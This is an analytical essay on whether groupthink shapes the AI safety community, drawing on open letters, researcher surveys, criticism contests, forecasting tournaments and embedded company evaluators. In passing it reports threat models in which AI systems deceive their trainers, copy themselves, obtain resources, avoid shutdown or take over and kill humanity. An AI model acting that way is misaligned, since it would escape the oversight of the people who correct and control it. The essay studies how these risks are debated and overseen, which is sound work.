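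Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, complained to the students that AI developers ignored ordinary engineering caution. He also feared that propagandists would use AI and that a machine might pursue a badly specified objective. He later signed the one-sentence statement and co-wrote the paper with Chan and colleagues. Treating the three lists of names as independent evidence would therefore count him three times.

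Everyone who answered Struckman and Kupiec did agree that companies were developing AI too fast. The students wrote their paper for a course, without peer review, and warned that their sample was tiny and biased. They contacted early signatories and people connected with MIT, and about three quarters did not reply. The 37 contributors can't represent the tens of thousands who signed, but their answers are enough to show that a signature on the pause letter is poor evidence of a belief in extinction.

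### What surveys of AI researchers add

People who run a survey can choose whom to ask, count those who don't answer and record how much the rest disagree. AI Impacts, a research group with close ties to the AI safety community, runs the best-known series of surveys of AI researchers. Its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. The median respondent gave about a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

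The wording of a question can change the answers, an effect called framing. When Grace and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5 percent. When they asked other respondents for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10 percent. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely.

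The effect on timelines was even larger. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they didn't expect machines to be able to fully automate every occupation until 2116. These milestones are close to equivalent, yet the answers are 69 years apart. Many AI researchers have probably never thought carefully about either question. Advocates and sceptics could each cite the date that suited their argument.

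Another problem is that only about 15 percent of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part. When Grace presented the results on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey.

Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 researchers are worried, and 24 percent of the worried ones answer a survey but only 12 percent of the others do. The survey then gets 600 replies from worried researchers and 900 from the rest. The response rate is 15 percent, as in 2023, and 40 percent of respondents are worried, compared with 25 percent of all the researchers. The bias could also run the other way if people annoyed by talk of extinction are especially keen to answer. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about the method have led critics to underrate the surveys.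 Open letters have a worse problem, because people who disagree with the text cannot record their opinion by signing.

The most recent round took place in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own survey a year earlier had about 1,200 more respondents. The answers came before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, so they may not reflect what researchers think now.

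The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts repeatedly, which makes changes of opinion easier to follow. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers from April and May 2026. The institute set a high bar for AGI, which had to be better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave 2047.

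These are forecasts of when AGI will arrive, so they don't estimate the danger. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Experts can therefore agree and still be wrong, and a better survey of their opinions won't correct that.

### Does a coalition need more than a shared conclusion?

Supporters of joint statements say that people can act together without sharing all their reasons. Mowshowitz collected several versions of this defence in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, after Ball's objections of October 2025. Ball had argued that people would not like signing any version of the prohibition on building superintelligence that was specific enough to enforce. Scott Alexander replied that a vague statement lets people discover that others share their concern, and they can then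 work out a plan.

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters rightly demanded a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws were far easier to put into practice. Daniel Kokotajlo called the statement "basically common sense" and agreed that much work remained. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have written it differently but supported it because he didn't want to quarrel over small differences.

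People can sign the same letter for different reasons without deceiving anyone, provided they agree on what it proposes. For example, a doctor who fears resistant bacteria and a campaigner who cares about animals can both support a ban on routine antibiotics in farming. But Tegmark presented the superintelligence statement with the words "experts want to ban it", while Stuart Russell, who also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and regarded it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

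Soares found a similar ambiguity in *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories want time to "address emerging risks". He suspected that the public would think of AI models that break into other companies' computers, while many signatories were thinking of machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thought it was the right choice. A clearer phrase would probably have lost supporters, so the ambiguity may have been good politics. But the organisers can't use the number of signatures as evidence that people agree about the danger, because they chose words that would hide disagreement.

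Apparent unity can also hurt the people who sign. Mowshowitz refused to sign the pause letter but was initially glad it existed. He later decided he had been wrong to be glad. He wrote that opponents used the letter for years to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, as though they had all wanted a pause in 2023.

### "Experts agree"

Organisers have sometimes claimed more than the signatories did. The signatories of the one-sentence statement agreed about priorities, but the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", was about the size of the danger. Someone can think that extinction from AI is much less likely than nuclear war and still want governments to work on both. The release also said that the signatories were a "historic coalition" that established extinction risk as one of the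 world's most important problems, but signatures can show only that people consider a problem important. To its credit, the center verified the signatures and pointed out that Meta's leaders had not signed.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's press release for the superintelligence statement, quotes Tegmark's claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". In the institute's poll, 5 percent of Americans supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark apparently counted everyone else as opposing the race, including people who were undecided or wanted only mild rules. A more relevant figure from the same poll is the 64 percent who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

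The release also says that "leading AI experts" believe superintelligence is less than ten years away. Some do, but the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert does not expect even AGI until 2050, although that group may be too cautious. The release bases its claim of "a growing global consensus" on the statement and a poll of one country.

Journalists have not always described open letters accurately. When the one-sentence statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that "experts have come together — again", which was true of the signatories, but a hurried reader might think it meant experts in general. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) was wrong about *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories had asked for the means to slow down later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated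 research* correctly reported that the text did not call for a stop or a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also correctly explained that the employees wanted tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary".

Some signatories overstated the agreement too. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that he was glad there was "consensus across labs", though perhaps one in 50 employees at his own company had signed. He may have meant only that people at every leading lab held this view, or that their senior researchers did. That summer, Willison (2026) described another open letter, which praised the tradition of building on and improving existing technology. Anthropic did not sign it and published its own position on models that anyone can download. Anyone who followed the news could see that the companies disagreed about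 important questions.

"Experts agree" can mislead unless the speaker says which experts and what they agree about. Many leading AI researchers and the heads of three leading companies have said that the risk of extinction from AI deserves worldwide attention. But nobody has shown that AI researchers in general consider extinction likely or want to stop AI development.

### Do members misjudge one another?

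Testing for Janis's symptom requires asking members what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, did this in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). It recruited about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all through a post on LessWrong, and promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale. They first gave their own opinion and later guessed what the alignment community as a whole believed.

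The alignment researchers surveyed by Berg and colleagues misjudged one another's views on several questions. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought the community did. They generally believed that someone could work on both capabilities and alignment, but predicted that their colleagues would consider the two incompatible. They were also more hopeful than they thought others were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI. When asked which single quality makes a person most effective, participants predicted that others would choose high intelligence about two and a half times as often as they did. Carla Zoe Cremer had criticised effective altruists for revering intelligence, and some alignment researchers may have mistakenly believed that their colleagues revered it.

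However, the participants were very accurate about which research the community considered promising. They knew that their colleagues favoured interpretability and tests of AI systems over more theoretical work. Researchers often discuss these preferences and can see what others publish, so they have more evidence than when they guess at a colleague's private hopes.

The errors look more like pluralistic ignorance, in which people underestimate how many others share their opinion, than the false-consensus effect Berg and colleagues compared them to, in which people overestimate this. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were uneasy about heavy drinking on campus but believed that the average student was comfortable with it. Students saw each other drinking but didn't know about each other's doubts.

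Pluralistic ignorance can produce an illusion of unanimity. If every member of a grant committee privately doubts that AGI will arrive within five years, but thinks the others are sure of it, they may all vote for projects designed for a five-year deadline. The survey does not show that this has happened. Participants guessed where the community's opinion leaned, and someone can think most colleagues expect AGI soon while knowing that many don't. Some complained in written answers that the field lacked a consensus on research strategy, which people under an illusion of unanimity would be unlikely to do.

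Another problem is that the participants were volunteers guessing about the whole community. If they expected AGI later than other alignment researchers did, their guesses could have been right about the community but looked wrong when compared with the volunteers' own views. Berg and colleagues called the project exploratory and suggested measuring such misjudgments regularly. Nobody seems to have published a similar survey of alignment researchers since, and opinions about AGI may have changed a lot after the advances and accidents of 2025 and 2026.

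Open letters may help members judge one another's views more accurately. The organisers of the 2023 sentence and the superintelligence statement both wrote that they wanted to create "common knowledge", so that people who were worried would know that others were worried too. Employees of Google and OpenAI had a similar purpose in February 2026, when they opposed government pressure on AI companies to drop limits on military uses. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their explanation that the attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A frightened employee who sees hundreds of colleagues' names learns that he is not alone. But he learns only that they signed those words, and he may still be wrong about their reasons or about the colleagues who didn't sign.

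### Grading the symptom

The illusion of unanimity is **not shown**. The only direct evidence is one survey of volunteers, who misjudged some of their colleagues' opinions but did not think everyone agreed. Nobody has identified a board, committee or research team in the AI safety community that went ahead with a decision because its members mistook silence for consent. Open letters have made the community look more united than it is, but the signatories disagreed openly about what they had signed. The letters are therefore better evidence of how coalitions present themselves to the public than of what members believe about one another.

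## Have criticism contests and adversarial collaborations helped?

Janis believed that a group could guard against groupthink by making criticism part of its routine. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, lists nine remedies from the 1982 edition of Janis's book. These five are the most relevant to AI safety, with the nearest thing that its researchers, funders or companies have tried:

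- Critical evaluators: the leader asks every member to look for faults in the plan. Effective altruists held a criticism contest in 2022, and two funders offered prizes for essays that might change their minds about AI.
- Impartial leaders: the leader keeps his own preference to himself at first. The two funders did the opposite and published their own estimates at the start, since entrants needed to know what they were arguing against.
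- Independent groups: separate teams work on the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute used separate teams in a 2022 tournament, and one funder has evaluators rate grant applications separately.
- Outside experts: people from outside the group challenge its core members. Open Philanthropy has published outside reviews of its research, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.
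- A devil's advocate: at least one member argues against the plan at every meeting. The nearest equivalent is a "red team", whose job is to attack a plan.

Janis also advised groups to hold a second-chance meeting before they announce a decision. One might have helped OpenAI's directors, who voted on a Thursday to remove Sam Altman and announced it the next day.

Psychologists have studied these remedies much less than groupthink itself. Rose reviewed more than sixty articles on groupthink and still recommended that researchers do more to test how to prevent it. They have studied the devil's advocate more closely than most other remedies.

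### Can a group assign someone to disagree?

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before she tested them. She describes her experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the first, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. The experimenters wrote all the messages that participants thought came from one another.

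Each participant learned that two of the others agreed with her that the award should be low. In different versions of the experiment, the third person also agreed, sincerely wanted a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used the same arguments. Afterwards, participants who had faced the sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who had faced the devil's advocate came up with more thoughts in favour of the view they already held.

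One possible explanation was that participants did not know what the devil's advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this by telling some groups that she agreed with the arguments she had to make, and others that she disagreed. What they were told made no difference. Groups with a sincere dissenter proposed more solutions to a management problem, and more creative ones, than groups with any kind of devil's advocate. Nemeth suspects that people take a dissenter seriously when she shows the courage to hold an unpopular view, and see little point in trying to persuade someone who is playing a part.

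These experiments measured people's thoughts and ideas, so they cannot show that sincere dissent leads to correct decisions. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) studied more experienced participants, 201 employees and managers working in groups of three, and also found an advantage for sincere dissent. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop a group from looking mainly for information that supported its favourite option.

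A devil's advocate may still be better than no critic at all. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in past research, groups with a devil's advocate generally did better than groups that relied on expert advice without conflict. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 research summary that also found better judgments among people who had heard a devil's advocate. A devil's advocate may work best alongside real disagreement. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008) found in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing choice when their members really disagreed and they also had a devil's advocate.

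*Doing EA Better* made a similar recommendation, that organisations hire people with unorthodox views so that teams would have members who could play devil's advocate sincerely. That fits the research better than asking loyal members to pretend to disagree, but it conflicts with the habit of hiring people for their "value-alignment".

### The 2022 criticism contest

Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022), in *Announcing a contest*, offered $100,000 in prizes for critical work on effective altruism, with top prizes of $20,000. They worried that members would defer to one another too much as the movement grew, and thought that careful criticism was often thankless. Another $100,000 was available for work likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment". The money came from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund.

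The judges were supposed to ask how much an entry had changed their minds about something important. Most had ties to the movement. They included Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, employees and a board member of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and several young researchers. At least two judges read every entry, and none could veto a winner.

The judges awarded a total of $120,000 to 31 of the 341 entries. Nobody won the additional $100,000. Alex Bates received the largest award, $25,000, for two essays on how the charity evaluator GiveWell handles uncertainty in its calculations. Lukas Gloor won $20,000 for a new approach to the ethics of creating future people.

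Jennifer Lin also won $20,000, for a review of an influential forecast of powerful AI. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system, partly by comparing training with the human brain and with the whole of evolution. The evolution comparison was meant to give an upper limit, since evolution had produced intelligence. Lin objected that researchers would have to choose which AI designs to search, and nobody knew how to choose a set sure to include one that worked. One of the judges wrote that the review had left them less convinced by the evolution comparison, but nobody seems to have shown that it changed a grant.

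Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* won $5,000. He described how physicists such as Leo Szilard pushed for an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first, although the German programme never came close. He worried that well-meaning AI researchers would one day convince themselves they were in a similar race. The prize didn't make anyone follow his warning. Less than four years later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, mainly because its competitors might carry on.

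The best evidence that a contest entry affected funding comes from global health. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant, who received an honourable mention, argued that GiveWell had not accounted for how the benefits of deworming children might fade over time. GiveWell agreed that doing so would make deworming look less effective, and calculated that an earlier correction would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. The three researchers had a specific calculation to criticise and an organisation that published its methods, which critics of a strategy for preventing AI catastrophe rarely have.

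A judge who read 170 entries wrote *What I learned from the criticism contest*. Most entrants made the same points, some of which dated back to 2011. The judge could not tell whether this meant that the movement ignored its critics or that critics did not read one another. An essay had persuaded the judge that effective altruists had been wrong to play down the health risks of a vegan diet for some people. The judge also thought that the deepest criticism takes about three years to change people, who by then have forgotten where the idea came from. That may well be true, but it would make a contest that worked slowly nearly impossible to distinguish from one that did not work.

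The organisers asked people to report any entry that had changed their minds or actions, but they do not appear to have published a count of the answers. They could have followed up by asking each criticised organisation, a year later, what it had changed and why.

### Did the judges reward only mild criticism?

Carla Zoe Cremer complained in 2021 that colleagues praised criticism in general while trying to stop her paper, "Democratising Risk". *Doing EA Better* applied a similar complaint to the contest. It called such contests "very valuable", but asked members not to deflect criticism by citing them as proof that somebody was already dealing with it. It also complained more broadly that members resisted "deep" critiques.

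Zvi Mowshowitz had argued much the same in an entry to the contest, *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022). He listed 21 assumptions that he thought effective altruists took for granted, and said that they wanted criticism of their tactics, and mostly of their strategy, "but only within the framework". He objected to a rule that let an entry count as critical even if it concluded that the original work was broadly right. The organisers had a good reason for the rule, because people who can win money only by finding faults will tend to exaggerate them. Mowshowitz recognised this danger but argued that a contest about changing minds should reward entries that change them.

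The judges gave Mowshowitz an honourable mention, although many of them disagreed with his list. He later called the essay "largely a failed experiment" that had changed few minds, if any, and added that its minor prize had in a sense proved his point. This charge is hard to answer because a prize can be taken as evidence of tolerance or as evidence that the criticism did no harm. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who won $5,000, described a related habit he called "EA judo", in which members answer a good objection by saying that effective altruism means doing the most good, so the objection has only improved it.

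The list of winners gives the charge some support. Only two of the ten largest awards, worth $10,000 together, went to essays that the organisers classed as broad criticism of the movement. But Gloor's prize-winning essay also challenged the basic assumption that ethics starts from an objective ranking of possible worlds. Nielsen suggested adding a second panel of judges who strongly opposed effective altruism. If both panels read the same entries and chose similar winners, the charge would look much weaker.

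When *Doing EA Better* appeared with its complaint about deep criticism, a reader asked for one high-quality example that the movement had not considered properly. Another reader pointed to an essay that *Doing EA Better* had mentioned, *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*. Its author, who used a pseudonym for fear of career damage, had entered it in the contest. The essay argued that a movement dependent on Bankman-Fried's money had an incentive to adopt opinions that suited him, and that the careers charity 80,000 Hours had covered him very favourably while benefiting from his donations. It did not win a prize, and FTX went bankrupt about six weeks after the results.

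The essay is a fair answer to the reader's request, because it criticised the movement's most powerful donor, who was also the source of the prize money. It did not predict the fraud, though, and one reader thought it would have had more effect if it had condemned cryptocurrency outright. After the results, one judge did recommend it as an entry that deserved more attention and praised it for pointing out the danger of relying on a few donors. It is also easy to find one prophetic essay among 341 after the disaster has happened.

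Other readers complained that *Doing EA Better* assumed effective altruists rejected anti-capitalist criticism because they were closed-minded, when they might simply have found the arguments weak. A funder can examine a deep objection carefully and still reject it. If the funder published its reasons, as *Doing EA Better* also asked, outsiders could judge whether it had examined the objection fairly.

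### Paying people to change a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund announced a contest that tried to measure changes of mind directly. The fund put the chance that someone would develop AGI by 2043 at 20 percent. If AGI arrived by 2070, it estimated a 15 percent chance that humanity would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe. An entrant who persuaded the fund to move the 15 percent estimate below 7 percent or above 35 percent could win $500,000. The prize could rise to $1.5 million if the estimate moved below 3 percent or above 75 percent.

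This design had an advantage over the criticism contest because the fund said in advance which belief an entrant had to change and by how much. But the fund would still have been the judge of whether it had changed its mind, and it would have had to pay people for convincing it that its grants were mistaken. FTX collapsed before the December deadline, so nobody found out whether the fund would have followed its own terms.

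Open Philanthropy ran a smaller version in 2023, the AI Worldviews Contest. It had $225,000 for six essays on the same two subjects. Its judges disagreed widely before they read any entries. Their estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 percent for AGI by 2043, and from about 5 to 50 percent for catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

Most of the winning essays argued that AI was less dangerous, or further away, than many safety researchers believed. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won $50,000 for arguing that interest rates were too low to suggest that markets expected AI to make everyone rich or dead within a few decades. Investors who expected either would see less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract money. Quintin Pope also won $50,000, for arguing that human evolution gives no evidence that AI systems will suddenly become uncontrollable.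 David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that the chance of AI deceiving its trainers by default was under 1 percent.

These prizes are evidence against the idea that funders pay only for mild criticism, since a donor who fully accepted the winning arguments would have had much less reason to fund AI safety. But the judges stressed that they did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and they had liked some of them for clearly stating a conclusion the judges rejected. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the judges' estimates again after the contest, though it already had their earlier figures and could easily have asked them the same two questions again.

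#### Outside reviews and separate ratings

Open Philanthropy had earlier asked outsiders to review its research. In 2021 one of its researchers, Joe Carlsmith, divided the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to reach about 5 percent. Open Philanthropy published comments from reviewers, including philosophers, forecasters and safety researchers. Their estimates ranged from 0.00002 percent, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77 percent, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

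A funder that wanted to hide disagreement would probably not have published those figures. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent the following year, but the change can't simply be credited to the reviewers, most of whom were less worried than Soares. Nobody has shown that the reviews affected a grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has changed how it chooses grants. Several evaluators separately estimate how much good each applicant could do with more money. A computer program then lets the evaluators take turns allocating shares of a budget, and they can discuss and revise their ratings before the donors decide. A project that one evaluator loves and five dislike can get money this way, even though it would lose a majority vote.

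The procedure affects who gets grants, and it should make it harder for one confident person to sway a whole committee. But the fund does not seem to have compared the results with an ordinary committee's choices. It could have an ordinary committee judge the same applications, then check several years later which projects had achieved more.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether experts and outsiders could persuade each other about threats to humanity. One of the institute's founders is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who had tested Janis's historical cases thirty years earlier. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general.

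Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The institute paid for accuracy on questions it could check, and for persuasive explanations. This design resembles Janis's advice to set up independent groups, and it also put people with opposite views on the same team.

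After four months, the AI experts and superforecasters had barely moved towards each other. The median expert still gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12 and about 2 percent. The experts were hardly a neutral sample, since about 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

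In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and AI experts an 8.6 percent chance, that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

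So the experts had been less wrong about how fast AI would improve. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and people with accurate short-run forecasts were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction. The tournament measured changes of mind better than any of the contests, and very few people changed their minds.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

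An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by people who disagree, designed to find out what would change either side's mind. The institute organised one in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, including Tetlock, published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

For eight weeks, the participants read and discussed each other's arguments. They also wrote forecasting questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their estimates of the long-term danger. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.1 percent. By the end, the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent.

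Rosenberg and colleagues considered several explanations for the remaining gap. They found little sign that people had failed to engage with the arguments or misunderstood them. The two groups also disagreed little about the next few years, and both expected AI to outperform people at most economically important work by the end of the century.

The sceptics and the worried participants differed mainly in their general beliefs about the world. The sceptics thought that extinction was an extraordinary claim that needed strong evidence, that technology would transform society slowly, and that people would respond to problems as they appeared. The worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments that a system with different goals and superior abilities would displace humanity. The groups came much closer when asked instead about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms,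 including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics' median estimate was then 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. Part of the apparent disagreement about whether AI was dangerous was therefore about how soon the worst could happen.

One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by roughly one point.

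An invented example helps to explain why even a good question would do so little to narrow the disagreement. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20 percent and thinks a test is equally likely to give an alarming or a reassuring result. She would move to 26 percent after an alarming result and to 14 percent after a reassuring one, so on average she expects to stay at 20. A sceptic at 0.1 percent might rise to 0.5 percent after the alarming result. Both would then be more worried, but the gap between them would grow from about 20 points to more than 25.

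The institute recruited participants because they disagreed, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. The result still makes one form of the groupthink charge less plausible, that the worried participants believed in the danger only because their friends never mentioned the objections. If that were true, eight weeks with well-informed sceptics should have changed their views more. Stubbornness could also explain why their views hardly changed, but the sceptics, most of whom did not belong to the AI safety community, hardly changed theirs either.

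No one seems to have published a follow-up on what the same 22 people think after the accidents of 2026. There is also no public evidence that a funder changed its grants because of the study. The study did at least produce a written list of what each side expected and what would count as a surprise, which people arguing about AI online rarely have.

### A joint statement by opponents

Two of the most discussed accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years and, in one of its two endings, kill everyone. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and predicts that AI's effects will spread over decades.

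That November, people from both projects published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* listing their points of agreement. They expected AI to be at least as important as the internet and to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed. They thought strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research would be bad.

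Each side could therefore accept much of the other's reasoning about the consequences of strong AGI while disagreeing about whether such AGI was near. That makes the statement more informative than most open letters. Readers knew which disagreements remained because both camps had already published long accounts of their views.

They also agreed on several policies, including more transparency from AI companies, outside audits and better-informed governments. These were among the least controversial proposals in the field, so it is hard to tell whether writing the article changed anyone's mind or only revealed existing agreement. The writers did not publish estimates from before and after their discussions, and no law or grant is obviously connected to the article. It may have done more to improve how the two camps treat each other, since people who have written together will find it harder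 to caricature one another.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators, who could do more than the occasional visiting experts that Janis recommended. An evaluator who is present while a company trains a model may learn of a problem months before release, when it is easier to fix.

As of early October, less than four weeks after the promises, neither company appears to have published the evaluators' names, the terms of their access or any findings, so there is no public evidence yet that an evaluator has changed a decision. The promises leave the most important terms open. An evaluator whom the company selects, pays and can dismiss will be less free than one who answers to a regulator. One who needs permission to publish would face the same kind of review that former OpenAI employees have complained about.

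American bank regulators have some experience with this arrangement. They keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks, with legal powers that AI evaluators would lack. Dozens of examiners were stationed at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost about $6 billion. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. He found that they deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors.

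Evaluators who spend every day in a company can start to think like its staff, and then they are not much use as outsiders. AI companies could reduce this risk by rotating evaluators and letting them report directly to the board. They would also need to recruit evaluators from beyond the usual organisations. METR has the relevant skills, but given its origins, its staff would still be part of the AI safety community even though they came from outside the company.

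Both companies could make the scheme measurable by publishing a record of each serious warning from an evaluator, what the company did about it, and how long that took. If a company delays a model because of such a warning, or lets an evaluator publish a finding that embarrasses it, outsiders will be able to check that the promise had an effect.
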